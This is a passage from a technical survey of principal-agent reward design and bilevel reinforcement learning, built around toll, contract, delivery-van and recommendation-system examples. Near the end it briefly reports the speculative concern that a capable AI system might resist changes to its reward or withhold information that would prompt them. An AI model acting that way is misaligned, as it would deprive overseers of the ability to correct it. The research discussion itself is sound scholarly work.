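The principal's values may also be part of the cause. Agarwal and colleagues say that abstaining is preferable to a wrong attempt, but their table assigns 0.5 to a wrong program that the auditor flags and only 0.1 to abstention. The original model's programs are wrong on about 85 percent of the LiveCodeBench tasks. If an auditor flagged all of its programs, right or wrong, the principal's value would be about 0.38 per task, compared with 0.1 if the solver always abstained.

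The results support changing the rewards more strongly than they support the controller's search. Over the 80 rounds, the controller used each of the eight profiles 8 to 11 times, about as often as if it had chosen at random. Its final estimates for the profiles ranged from 0.260 to 0.278, while the random scores had a standard deviation of at least 0.3. Rotating through the profiles in a fixed order might have worked just as well, but Agarwal and colleagues do not report this comparison.

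The estimates also do not measure Φ(r), the value of a profile once the agents have adapted to it. The default profile ranked third of the eight, with an estimate of 0.271, but the controller had tested it for one round at a time, on agents trained under other profiles. When Agarwal and colleagues used it throughout training, the principal's value stayed negative because the auditor almost stopped flagging programs.

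Longer rounds might bring the estimates closer to Φ(r). With about the same total training and one run per setting, the principal's value was highest with 40 long rounds, lower with 80 rounds, and lowest with 160 short rounds.

Another run shows that a trained agent can be far from its best response. The solver, trained alone with a reward of 1 for a correct program and 0.1 for abstaining, learned to abstain on 97.5 percent of the validation tasks. The solver from the main experiment solved 42 percent of these tasks when it had to attempt them all, so attempting every task would have earned about four times as much as always abstaining. A principal that calculated the best response to this reward would have expected a useful solver.

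## Behaviour that rewards cannot bring about

A principal that knows its objective and can measure it may still be unable to get the behaviour it wants. Incentives may be too expensive, or there may be no reward that singles out the right policies. The agent may also respond abruptly, wrongly or strategically.

### Ties and jumps

Without an entropy term, the driver in the toll example takes the fast road whenever the toll is below 1 and the ring road whenever it is above 1. The city's score is then

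G = −1 − 0.05ν² for ν < 1, and G = −0.05ν² for ν > 1.

A toll just above 1 gives a G of about −0.05, but the gradient is −0.1ν on both sides of the jump. Gradient ascent from any start between 0 and 1 therefore lowers the toll to 0, where G is −1. Starting higher, at a toll of 2 for example, does not help, because each small reduction saves the city running costs. Once the toll drops below 1, the driver returns to the fast road, and the city keeps lowering the toll.

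At a toll of exactly 1, the driver is indifferent, so G is −0.05 if the driver takes the ring road and −1.05 otherwise. An optimistic bilevel problem assumes that the agent breaks ties in the principal's favour, and a pessimistic one assumes the opposite. If S(ν) is the set of best responses to ν, the two problems are

optimistic: maximise over ν the largest G(ν, θ) with θ in S(ν);

pessimistic: maximise over ν the smallest G(ν, θ) with θ in S(ν).

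The optimistic city charges a toll of exactly 1. The pessimistic city has no best toll, because its score keeps rising as the toll falls toward 1 but drops to −1.05 at exactly 1. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (Wei, Han and Fu, 2026) solves the optimistic problem with an algorithm that allows several best responses.

Pessimism lowers the score only slightly here, since a toll of 1.01 scores −0.051. In a task with many steps, Ben-Porat and colleagues break ties by adding a tiny bonus to every action of the desired policy. The bonus doubles with each step further from the end, so each bonus exceeds the sum of the later ones. Without the doubling, the agent might leave the desired route to reach a longer one with more bonuses on it. Their proof covers tasks in which the agent never returns to a state.

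A little entropy smooths the jump but may not provide a useful gradient. With an entropy weight of 0.1, a city that starts without a toll stops raising it at about 0.005, where the driver still hardly responds. Lowering the weight in stages from 1 to 0.1, as Chen and colleagues do, works better. The toll falls from 1.98 to about 1.42, which would also deter a driver who never chooses at random.

### Bonuses on a budget

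In Ben-Porat and colleagues' model, as in Zhang and Parkes's policy teaching, the principal adds non-negative bonuses to the agent's own reward. The bonuses can total at most B across all states and actions. The agent picks a deterministic policy that maximises the total of its own reward and the bonuses, and breaks ties in the principal's favour.

The principal's payoff can jump more than once as the budget grows. In the route example from Ben-Porat and colleagues, a bonus of 1 raised the principal's payoff from 2 to 3.5. Another route in that example is worth 6 to the agent and 5 to the principal. The agent's favourite route is worth 8 to the agent, so a budget of 2 is enough to raise the principal's payoff to 5.

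Like Zhang and Parkes, Ben-Porat and colleagues prove by reduction from the knapsack problem that finding the best bonuses is NP-hard. In their version, the agent faces one of n tasks, drawn uniformly at random. Doing task i lowers the agent's reward by cᵢ and is worth vᵢ to the principal. The agent does the task only for a bonus of at least cᵢ, so the principal wastes any smaller bonus.

For example, suppose the budget is 10 and three tasks cost the agent 6, 5 and 5 and are worth 9, 7 and 7 to the principal. The task that costs 6 offers the most value per unit of budget. But paying for it leaves only 4, too little for either of the others, so the principal expects 9/3 = 3. Paying for the two cheaper tasks gives 14/3, or about 4.7. With 40 tasks, the principal would have about 1.1 trillion combinations to compare.

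Ben-Porat and colleagues give efficient approximation algorithms for two classes of problem, both of which are still NP-hard to solve exactly. Their STAR algorithm handles stochastic trees, where moves can have random results but each state has only one state leading to it. It works backwards from the final states. To make the agent take action a in state s, the principal has to offer at least

Q(s, a⁰) − Q(s, a),

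where a⁰ is the agent's favourite action and Q is its value without any bonuses. If the favourite is worth 5 and the other action 4.2, the bonus is 0.8.

This minimum bonus leaves the agent exactly as well off as before. Bonuses further down the tree therefore don't change how much the agent values getting there, so STAR can calculate the bonus for each action separately. It then finds the best way to divide the remaining budget among the possible next states. To limit the number of possible divisions, it rounds budgets to small units, which requires some extra budget. With a budget of B(1 + α), STAR does at least as well as the best possible use of B. Halving α takes about eight times as much computation.

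The DFAR algorithm handles tasks with no randomness and a fixed number of steps, H. Different routes may now lead to the same state, so STAR could assign it several conflicting budgets. DFAR instead lists, for each state, the pairs of total rewards that the agent and the principal could get from there on. It discards a pair if another is at least as good for both and better for one. At the starting state, it picks the best remaining pair for the principal that gives the agent at most B less than its favourite policy would. The result is exact if all rewards are multiples of a small number ε. Otherwise, DFAR needs a budget of B + Hε to come within Hε of the principal's best payoff under budget B. With five steps and ε = 0.01, both the extra budget and the possible loss are 0.05.

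On 10,000 randomly generated five-step problems, DFAR did better than this guarantee. But the experiment drew the two parties' rewards independently, so the principal averaged 2.5 out of 5 without offering the agent any extra reward. A principal whose interests directly opposed the agent's would start lower and probably need a larger budget.

### Sets of policies that no reward picks out

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) show in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that even a principal who has no budget limit and can choose every reward cannot achieve every goal. Their principal has a set of acceptable policies and wants a reward that makes exactly those policies optimal. The reward must be Markov, meaning it depends on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, but not on earlier history.

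A small delivery problem shows the difficulty. A van makes one trip in the morning and one in the evening, each through either the east or the west village. The city wants one trip through each village, in either order. The MDP has two states, morning and evening. Writing EW for east in the morning and west in the evening, the four policies are EE, EW, WE and WW, and the acceptable ones are EW and WE. Whatever rewards the city chooses,

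V(EW) + V(WE) = V(EE) + V(WW),

because both sides contain the same four rewards. If EW and WE are both optimal with value M, the right side is 2M. Neither EE nor WW can be worth more than M, so each must be worth exactly M and is optimal too. Abel and colleagues give a similar two-state example, and another in which an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction but may choose which.

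This limit matters mainly to a principal that wants to leave the agent a choice. The city can make EW the only optimal policy by charging for visits to the west village in the morning and the east village in the evening. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general rule that a Markov reward can make any chosen set of actions optimal in each state, but every combination of those actions is then optimal too. The city might still want to allow both orders because the driver knows which village has an urgent delivery that morning.

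A looser requirement is that every acceptable policy should score higher than every unacceptable one, though acceptable policies may score differently from each other. This helps if the city objects only to WW. A reward of 1 for each trip through the east village gives EE a score of 2, EW and WE a score of 1, and WW a score of 0. But a van that maximises its reward will always choose EE. For the original goal, even the looser requirement cannot be met, because the scores of EW and WE add up to the same total as those of EE and WW, so EW and WE cannot both score higher than EE and WW.

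Abel and colleagues also provide an efficient test for finite problems. A policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights that depend on how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, so a linear program can search for rewards that give all acceptable policies the same value and a higher value than every unacceptable policy that differs from one of them in a single action. If it finds no such rewards, none exist. They tested 200 randomly chosen sets of policies in each of several small environments, and in nearly all cases some of the sets were inexpressible. Sets of very different policies were harder to express.

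Adding information to the state solves the van's problem. If the evening state records which village the van passed through in the morning, the city can charge it for using the same village again. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* mentions a similar solution to one of the examples from Abel and colleagues. A non-Markov reward that depends on the morning's choice would also work, but standard learning algorithms assume Markov rewards. Recording every trip quickly becomes impractical, since twenty trips, each through one of two villages, have about a million possible histories. Often a summary is enough. If the city only cares how many trips go through each village, the state only needs to include a count with 21 possible values.

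Another option is to use several rewards at once. Miura (2023) proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that multidimensional Markov rewards can characterise every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies. For the van, one reward could count trips through the east village and another could count trips through the west village, with at least 1 required on each. But an ordinary agent maximises a single number, so the van would need a learning method that handles such requirements. A random policy could also meet both requirements on average without doing what the city wants. If the van chose a village by coin toss before each trip, it would average one trip a day through each, but on half of all days it would pass through the same village twice.

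A principal may want randomness for its own sake, for example so that thieves cannot predict a security van's route. No Markov reward can make a random policy the only optimal one. If it is optimal to choose each village half the time, both choices must be equally good, and always choosing east is optimal too. Entropy regularisation removes this restriction. With entropy weight κ, the reward

r(s, a) = κ log π̂(a | s)

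makes π̂ the unique best policy, provided that π̂ gives every action a positive probability. If κ = 1 and the van should choose east 70 percent of the time, the rewards are −0.36 for east and −1.20 for west. The drawback is that no finite reward can then make the van choose east every time.

### Hidden actions

*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) points out that a principal that sees only outcomes cannot be certain which action produced them. In the contract example from Ivanov and colleagues, the agent can take an action that costs 0.8 and succeeds 90 percent of the time, or a free one that succeeds 10 percent of the time. The principal pays 1 for success and expects to keep 0.5.

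Their full example repeats this choice once. If the principal pays 1 for success in both rounds, it expects to keep 1 in total. It can keep more by threatening to pay nothing in the second round if the first round fails. The agent expects to gain 0.1 from a second round with payment and nothing from one without, so a first payment of 0.9 gives the agent the same incentive as a payment of 1. Ivanov and colleagues put the principal's payoff at 1.04. They count the second round after a failure as worth nothing to the principal, but the free action still succeeds one time in ten, so the correct figure is about 1.06.

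Under this threat, the agent can also be punished after taking the costly action, because the first round still fails 10 percent of the time. After a failure, the principal would do better by offering the payment again. Ivanov and colleagues therefore look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the principal offers the best available contract in every state, whatever happened before. Their algorithm alternates between finding the agent's best response and improving the contracts. In a task with T steps, it finishes after at most T + 1 iterations, because each iteration settles the contracts one step further back from the end.

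*Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* instead lets the principal commit in advance to threats, which may require payments that depend on history. Suppose success and failure in the example above lead to the same second-round state. A principal whose payments depend only on the current state and the next one can no longer reward past success and expects 1, while a principal that remembers the first outcome still gets 1.06. In general, finding the best payments that ignore history is NP-hard, even approximately, but an efficient algorithm can find nearly optimal payments that use it. The algorithm summarises the history in a single number, called a promise, which is the gain the agent should expect from then on. In the example, the promise is 0.1 after a success and 0 after a failure.

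### Agents that learn imperfectly

When a payment is only just enough to persuade the agent, a slightly smaller one fails. If the principal in the one-round contract offers 0.99 for success instead of 1, the agent takes the free action and the principal's expected payoff falls from 0.50 to 0.06. Offering 1.01 reduces the payoff only to 0.49. Ivanov and colleagues propose such small extra payments, which they call nudging, to allow for errors in what the principal has learned about the agent.

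The authors of the promise-based algorithm use a different safety margin. They replace each payment p with

(1 − √ε) p + √ε r,

where r is the principal's reward for the outcome and ε is the most the agent could have gained by ignoring the principal's recommendations. This gives the agent a small share in the principal's success, which limits the damage however it breaks ties. Over H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the principal loses at most (H + 1)√ε. With ten steps and ε = 0.0001, that is 0.11.

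In practice, learned contracts may tolerate some error without these additions. On randomly generated game trees, Ivanov and colleagues came within 1 to 2 percent of the principal's best payoff without nudging, although their principal recommended the best action in only about 90 percent of states. They also tested the Coin Game, where two agents collect coins on a grid and gain 1 for a coin of their own colour and 0.2 for one of the other colour. The principal, which can see the agents' actions in this game, learned to pay them just over 30 percent of their total reward, and agents newly trained under these contracts came close to the best possible total. Spending the same amount as a fixed share of the total reward worked much less well. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) uses policy gradients to learn simpler contracts, in which payments are a linear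 function of the rewards the agents collect.

An agent can also respond optimally to wrong beliefs about the world. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) studies a principal that knows the true transition probabilities and an agent that relies on wrong ones. Suppose the agent in the contract example believes that the costly action always succeeds. A payment of 0.89 is then enough to persuade it to take that action. The agent expects to gain 0.09 but on average gains nothing, and the principal keeps 0.6 instead of 0.5. If the agent believes that the costly action succeeds only 70 percent of the time, the principal must pay 1.33 and keeps just 0.2.

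In 20 random problems, Yılmaz and colleagues found that the principal promised mistaken agents more but paid them less, and ended up better off. It can do this by promising large payments for outcomes the agent thinks are more likely than they are. When the principal does not know what the agent believes, it starts with a list of possible beliefs and updates their probabilities based on the agent's choices. Contracts that rely on the agent's mistakes may not last. At a payment of 0.89, an agent that discovered the true success rate would switch to the free action.

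### Agents that look ahead

An agent may also change its behaviour to influence the principal's next decision. Suppose the city doesn't know how much the driver values the fast road, so it charges a toll of 0.5 for one trial trip. If the driver takes the ring road, the city keeps the toll at 0.5 permanently. Otherwise it raises the toll to 1.5. A driver with no entropy term who thinks only about the present takes the fast road, gains 0.5, and gains nothing afterwards. A driver who looks ahead takes the ring road once and then gains 0.5 on every later trip, which is worth 4.5 in total with a discount factor of 0.9 per trip. The city ends up with a score of −1.01 per journey instead of −0.11.

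Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, suggest that the principal should react more slowly. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the principal learns of each action only after D rounds, an agent with discount factor γ can gain at most γᴰ/(1 − γ) later by misleading the principal, so it will never give up more than that now. In the toll example, if the result of the trial does not affect the toll until the 22nd trip afterwards, the driver's later gains are worth 0.49, less than the 0.5 given up in the trial. A more patient driver, with a discount factor of 0.99, would require a delay of 459 trips, during which the city learns nothing from the trial.

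Even with a delay, the agent's response is only close to optimal, and the jump at a toll of 1 makes small errors harmful. If the driver may give up as much as 0.1 to mislead the city, they could make either choice at any toll between 0.9 and 1.1. The city should therefore charge slightly more than 1.1, which scores about −0.06. Haghtalab and colleagues design learning algorithms that tolerate such errors.

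A driver can also gain by pretending not to care about the toll. *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2024) considers a follower that knows the leader's rewards and cares about its own average reward over time. The leader uses a no-regret algorithm, so on average it eventually does about as well as with the best single action in hindsight. Such a follower can steer the leader towards an outcome that suits the follower. For instance, the driver could take the fast road at every toll the city tries. The city would conclude that tolls only add running costs and would abolish them. The driver loses money while the city is learning, but uses the road for free from then on.

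Manipulation does not always defeat the principal. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) finds that in most games, a leader that starts without information can still learn effectively against a fully informed strategic follower. The risk also depends on how much one agent can influence the principal. If the city sets its toll from the behaviour of 10,000 drivers, one driver who gives up a trip changes the observed share of fast trips by only 0.01 percentage points, so the sacrifice is hardly worthwhile unless many drivers coordinate. Ordinary training also gives an agent no direct reason to influence later reward updates, because it rewards the agent only for what happens within each trajectory. The risk is greater with a large customer or a company that deals with the same principal for years.

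## Objectives that the agent's decision process does not contain

Much of what a government or a company cares about does not appear in the agent's trajectories, so G, which is an average score of those trajectories, does not measure it. The discussion so far has assumed that G measures what the principal cares about, and has focused on the difficulty of getting the agent to serve it.

### Three meanings of "external"

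Chakraborty and colleagues motivate their workshop paper with social welfare, sustainability and market stability. An objective can be external to the agent in three ways:

| Kind of objective | Example | Can a trajectory score U(τ) express it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unrewarded effect: the agent's reward omits it, but the principal can compute it from the trajectory | The energy a robot arm uses | Yes |
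| Unrecorded fact: it depends on something that no state or action records | Whether a school was open when a car drove past | Only on average |
| Distributional objective: it is not an average of trajectory scores at all | Equality between households, or a limit on risk | No |

Their definition covers only unrewarded effects, because it rates a policy by its average trajectory score, E[ U(τ) ]. Two trajectories with the same states and actions get the same score, whatever else happened. The average is also linear in the trajectory probabilities, so if half of a policy's trajectories come from policy A and half from policy B, its score must be halfway between theirs. Variance does not follow this rule. If A always causes a harm of 0 and B always causes a harm of 10, each has zero variance, but the even mixture has a variance of 25.

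A single agent's trajectory can leave out an objective such as market stability. Suppose each of 100 traders sells on 10 percent of days. If they decide independently, there will be practically no days when more than half of them sell. If they all follow the same signal, they all sell together on one day in ten. Each trader's own trajectories have the same distribution in both markets, so scoring one trader's behaviour cannot distinguish a stable market from one that keeps crashing.

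The household tax example fits the definition only because it scores social welfare by one household's assets, purchases and taxes, without comparing households.

### A school on the fast road

In the toll example, each fast trip harmed the residents by 2. Suppose this is the average of a harm of 4 when a school on the road is open and 0 when it is closed, with the school open half the time. The driver's state doesn't include whether the school is open, and the toll doesn't depend on it.

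The city can still score a fast trip at 1 − 2 = −1, so expected welfare before running costs is −p, as before. No toll can raise this above 0, and it approaches 0 as the driver stops using the fast road. A policy that had the school hours as an input would use the fast road only when the school was closed, yielding 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. No toll in the city's model can achieve this, so its algorithm could converge perfectly without revealing the missing 0.5.

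If the toll could follow the school hours, the driver would not need to know them. With the usual running costs, the best toll would be about 3.04 when the school is open. When it is closed, the city would pay drivers about 1.03 to use the fast road. Welfare would average 0.01 per journey, compared with −0.47 under the best single toll.

### Leaving the harm out

Suppose the city leaves the residents out of U. A fast trip then scores 1, which is the driver's gain, and the measured objective is p − 0.05ν². The city therefore pays the subsidy of 1.03 all the time, as if the school never opened, and 88 percent of journeys use the fast road. The measured score rises from 0.73 to 0.83, while true welfare falls from −0.73 to −0.94.

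The convergence theorem applies no matter what U leaves out, as with the private road company. The process converges at a subsidy of 1.03, where the gradient of the measured objective is zero. But the gradient of true welfare there is 0.206, slightly steeper than the 0.197 at the start.

A partial omission does less damage:

| Harm the city counts per fast trip | Toll it chooses | Share of journeys on the fast road | True welfare |
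|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.67 | 16% | −0.51 |
| 2 (correct) | 1.98 | 27% | −0.47 |
| 1.5 | 1.23 | 44% | −0.52 |
| 1 | 0 | 73% | −0.73 |
| 0 | −1.03 | 88% | −0.94 |

A city that overestimates the harm by half, or underestimates it by a quarter, still gets most of the possible improvement. The result is worse than with no toll only if the city estimates the harm at less than 1, because fast trips then appear to do more good than harm.

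### When omissions are disastrous

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study how much damage an incomplete objective can do. In their model, a human wants more of each of several attributes of the world, but limited resources force trade-offs. A robot optimises a proxy that includes only some of these attributes. If the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the robot could lower it further and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy.

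This result alone does not imply disaster, because the lowest level may be tolerable. The main theorem adds two conditions. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either infeasible or undesirable. (Formally, for any level of utility, the feasible states with at least that utility must form a compact set.) This holds, for example, when utility and resource use both add up across attributes, each attribute always requires at least some fixed amount of resources, and the value of further gains relative to the resources they require shrinks towards zero. Second, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. If both conditions hold, then for any level of utility, however low, a low enough floor for the omitted attribute lets the robot eventually push utility down to that level.

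The paper's example is a recommendation system whose designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but whose proxy includes only the first two. Utility is the sum of the four amounts, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If the system starts with amounts of 1, 1, 7 and 7, utility is 16. Moving resources towards the first two raises utility to 20, when all four amounts are 5. If the system continues, it ends with about 7.07, 7.07, 0 and 0, and utility drops to 14.1. Early gains in utility are therefore weak evidence that a proxy is safe to optimise further.

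The loss in this example is limited because, under a rule based on squares, a negative amount would use up resources instead of freeing them. The loss in the toll example is also limited. Each journey causes a net loss of at most 1, so true welfare before running costs cannot fall below −1. The theorem's unlimited losses require an omitted attribute that can fall much further.

In their model, the robot's own objective is incomplete. A two-level method is meant to correct such omissions by adjusting the agent's reward until it serves the principal's fuller objective. If the principal's objective is also incomplete, the same problem occurs at the upper level.

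An objective can also fail badly even if it includes everything that matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* concerns omissions, while *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a proxy that rewards a useful intermediate step as if it were valuable in itself. Suppose reaching a final goal gives a reward of 100, but the agent then needs about 100 steps before it can try again, so it averages about 1 per step. If the proxy gives a reward of 5 per step for waiting at an intermediate point, the agent will stay there and never reach the goal.

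### Incomplete contracts

Economists and lawyers have long known that people usually cannot write down everything they want from an agent. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare a reward function with a contract. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every state of the world. Real contracts have gaps because people cannot foresee every situation, because drafting is expensive, or because a court could not observe or verify the relevant facts. The parties may also leave gaps on purpose and plan to renegotiate when they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that errors in rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should look for the best incomplete reward.

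Economists would call the school hours in the toll example non-contractible, because the toll cannot depend on whether the school was open if nobody can check. The comparison with contracts is limited because a human agent has its own interests, whereas the designer of an AI system gives it its goal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a conflict still arises when the reward differs from what people value, because the system then pursues the reward even at their expense.

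According to contract theory, a principal may do better with a weaker incentive for the part of the agent's work that it can measure. In 1991, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom suggested paying teachers a fixed salary instead of rewarding test scores, so that teachers do not neglect creative problem-solving.

For example, suppose a bus driver who hurries by an amount x saves passengers x in time, bears a personal cost of x²/2 and causes x²/2 in unmeasured discomfort and danger. A bonus of b per unit of time saved makes the driver choose x = b. If the company ignores the unmeasured loss, it sets b at 1, and the total benefit is 1 − ½ − ½ = 0. A bonus of 0.5 gives 0.5 − 0.125 − 0.125 = 0.25. To choose the weaker bonus, the company needs a rough idea of how fast discomfort grows with hurry, but it doesn't have to measure the discomfort on each trip.

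Human agents also fill gaps in their contracts. A worker paid by the box to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase that the contract does not mention, because breaking it could lead to a claim for damages, a bad reputation or embarrassment. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock over a vase in its path. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose building systems that predict which actions a community would condemn and assign a lower value to those actions. They do not want designers to hard-code a fixed list of norms, because norms depend on context. If the boxes contained urgently needed medical equipment, many people would accept a broken vase. Their proposal is a research programme that a principal could not yet use with PARL.

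### Adding facts to the state

The most direct remedy for an unrecorded fact is to add it to the state. Once the state includes the school hours, the harm becomes an unrewarded effect, which U can express exactly. The city also needs a toll that can vary with those hours.

Each recorded fact multiplies the number of states, as the delivery van's trip history did. Collecting the facts may be expensive or invade people's privacy. The principal also has to know which facts matter, and a city that has forgotten the residents does not know this.

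If one joint state recorded every agent's state, market stability would be a property of a single, larger trajectory. Wei and colleagues use a joint state for a leader that pays several followers and whose reward depends on all their states and actions. The joint state space grows exponentially with the number of followers, so five robots on a grid of 25 squares have about 9.8 million joint positions. Their model also assumes that followers start, move and choose independently, which would rule out a crash caused by traders following the same signal. The model would need to include that signal, because otherwise the leader's reward could penalise a crash that has almost no probability in the model.

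### Auditing outcomes

The principal can instead measure outcomes directly for a sample of trajectories. Let y be the harm an inspector finds after trajectory τ. The probability of seeing both is

ρ(τ; θ*(ν)) · P(y | τ).

If P(y | τ) does not depend on ν, it drops out of the gradient as the transition probabilities do, so the city can use measured harm instead of a formula for harm. The city also does not need to inspect every trip. If it inspects one fast trip in ten and multiplies the harm it finds by ten, the average is still correct, though noisier.

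With harms of 4 and 0, an estimate from 100 inspected trips has a standard error of 0.2, which is small enough to establish that the average harm exceeds 1, the point at which the city should start charging. Rare disasters are much harder to audit. Suppose one fast trip in a thousand causes a harm of 2,000 and the others cause none. The average is still 2, but the same precision now takes about 100,000 inspections. After 1,000 inspections, there is a 37 percent chance that the city has seen no harm at all, in which case it would pay drivers to use the road.

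An audit can also mislead when drivers react to something the city does not record. Suppose many drivers take their children to the school, so the fast road is worth 3 to a driver when the school is open and 1 when it is closed. Without a toll, drivers use it on 95 percent of journeys in school hours and 73 percent at other times. The average fast trip causes a net loss of 0.13, which suggests that the city should discourage such trips. But a toll mainly deters drivers outside school hours, when fast trips do no harm. A toll of 2 lowers welfare from −0.11 to −0.23 per journey, before running costs.

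The formula fails here because P(y | τ) depends on the toll. As the toll rises, a larger share of the remaining fast trips takes place in school hours. Comparing total welfare with and without the toll would reveal the mistake. This comparison does not require a model of the driver, but it does require a separate trial for each parameter, which the hypergradient was meant to avoid.

### Caution and revision

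A principal that suspects its objective is incomplete can limit how far it changes the reward. Suppose the city multiplies its penalty on ν² by ten while it searches for a toll. If U omits the residents, the city now stops at a subsidy of 0.18, and true welfare falls only to −0.77. If U is correct, the city stops at a toll of about 0.22, and true welfare rises to −0.69 instead of −0.47. The larger penalty therefore prevents about five-sixths of the damage in the first case but loses about five-sixths of the benefit in the second.

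Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a more targeted kind of caution, in which the robot must leave every omitted attribute unchanged. Any gain in a suitable proxy is then a real gain, but they acknowledge that protecting a large and unknown set of attributes is difficult. In the toll example, the residents' nuisance would stay the same only if the number of fast trips did, so the city could achieve nothing with its toll.

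They also allow the human to replace the proxy at regular intervals. This does not help against the worst possible robot, which might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before anyone could react, so the human's safest choice is to switch it off immediately. They therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning it sacrifices omitted attributes only as much as the proxy requires. The human can then guarantee an improvement by putting the attributes that currently matter most into the proxy and revising it before the robot has changed the world too much.

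In the recommendation example, an extra unit of an attribute uses more of the budget when there is already more of that attribute. Revenue and engagement quality are therefore the right proxy at the start, when their amounts are 1 and those of diversity and well-being are 7. When all four amounts reach 5, the attributes matter equally, and the human should stop the robot. To know when to stop it, the human has to keep watching diversity and well-being, which the proxy leaves out.

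Combining both remedies makes the process converge to the best possible state, provided the robot keeps all other attributes fixed and each new proxy contains the attributes that matter most and least at that moment. The proof also requires the human's utility to be concave and the constraint to be convex, which rules out local optima like the one in the toll example with a more valuable fast road.

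A principal using a two-level method could revise U in the same way, but PARL's theorem assumes a fixed objective, so its guarantee would start again after every revision. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out a further problem if the agent can act strategically. A human contractor may demand payment to accept new terms, and a sufficiently capable AI system might similarly resist a change to its reward or withhold information that would prompt one. They call this last possibility speculative, and suggest that an agent uncertain about the right reward may welcome human corrections.

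### Scoring the whole distribution

Equality is a distributional objective under some definitions but not others. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, list three measures of social welfare. If uᵢ is the expected total reward of person i and there are n people, the measures are

utilitarian: Σ uᵢ;

Nash: (Π uᵢ)^(1/n);

egalitarian: min uᵢ.

Suppose two people want a single prize worth 1. Giving it to either person for certain scores 1 on the utilitarian measure and 0 on the Nash and egalitarian measures. A fair coin toss gives each person an expected reward of ½, so it scores 1 on the utilitarian measure and ½ on the other two. An average of trajectory scores would give the coin toss the same score as the two certain choices, so it cannot reproduce the Nash or egalitarian measure. A principal that cares about final results instead of fair chances can still use a trajectory score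 if the trajectory includes everyone's rewards. It would score each result by the reward of the worst-off person, which is 0 in all three arrangements.

The principal can extend the hypergradient to such objectives. If F depends on several average scores m₁ to mₖ, then

∇F = Σ (∂F/∂mᵢ) ∇mᵢ.

Each ∇mᵢ is an ordinary hypergradient, and the factor in front is a weight that the principal recalculates each round. Suppose two groups have expected rewards of 4 and 1. Under the Nash measure, the weights are 0.25 and 1, so a small gain for the poorer group counts four times as much as the same gain for the richer one. A tax change that gives the richer group 0.3 and takes 0.1 from the poorer one raises the utilitarian measure by 0.2 but lowers the Nash measure from 2 to 1.97.

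These objectives are harder to optimise. The Nash weights grow without limit as a group's reward approaches zero, which violates the smoothness assumption in the convergence proof. The egalitarian measure has a kink wherever a different group becomes the worst off. It is also easy to underestimate. If two groups both have a true reward of 1, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 0.9 or 1.1, the lower of the two estimates averages 0.95 rather than 1.

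Some measures of risk need only a small change to the formulation. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) classes the usual goal of maximising expected reward as risk-neutral. One of the certainty equivalents in its title is the average of the worst outcomes, known as conditional value at risk. If X is a trajectory's total score, the average of the worst 10 percent is the largest value over c of

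c − E[ max(c − X, 0) ] / 0.1.

For a fixed c, the formula is an ordinary average of trajectory scores. The principal can therefore treat c as one more parameter, which changes U but not the agent's reward. A policy that scores 1 in 95 percent of cases and −9 in the rest has a higher average (0.5) than a policy that always scores 0. But its worst tenth averages −4, which the formula gives at c = 1, so a risk-averse principal prefers the policy that always scores 0.

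A strict limit on risk also needs a constraint, and G has none. Saxena and Aggarwal constrain only the agent's expected cost, which still allows rare disasters.

More expressive objectives are generally harder to optimise. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 ways of specifying an objective by the policy rankings each can produce. They find none that is both dominantly expressive and straightforward to optimise with current techniques. They say that arbitrary trajectory scores are usually intractable to optimise, and they suspect that the most expressive formalisms are intractable in general.

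The two-level method partly avoids this problem because the agent only maximises an ordinary reward, while the principal judges the results by the more complicated objective. But the principal can choose only among behaviours that its rewards can bring about. Without an entropy term, for example, no Markov reward can ensure that the agent chooses between two actions with equal probability.

### Who chooses the objective

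Someone has to choose between these measures and decide whose welfare to include. In the applications that Saxena and Aggarwal list, the principal's objective comes from people's preference labels, an expert's demonstrations or the designer, but the mathematics is the same no matter who supplies the objective.

Zhang and colleagues propose a framework called social environment design, in which the people affected vote on the objective. In each round, participants report their preferences, and a voting rule selects a measure of social welfare. A principal then sets the rules of a simulated economy, such as its tax rates, to maximise that measure. The participants act in the economy for a while, and the next round starts where the last one ended. Zhang and colleagues propose this partly because human policy-makers may favour special interests or their own re-election over the public.

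The vote does not remove this problem entirely. The voting rule takes the principal's own preferences as an input, which Zhang and colleagues say can represent moral commitments or other biases, and even allow a principal that cares only about revenue. The framework also assumes that the principal maximises whatever the vote selects. If a private company ran the toll road, residents could vote for social welfare and the company could still set the toll of 1.26 that maximises its profit. Some outside body would need the power to check and enforce the result.

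Zhang and colleagues illustrate the proposal with a game in which players collect apples, and the apples stop growing back if players pick an area bare. The principal taxes the apples in three brackets and shares the revenue equally. Its objective is

η × (total apples collected) + (1 − η) × (apples collected by the player with the fewest),

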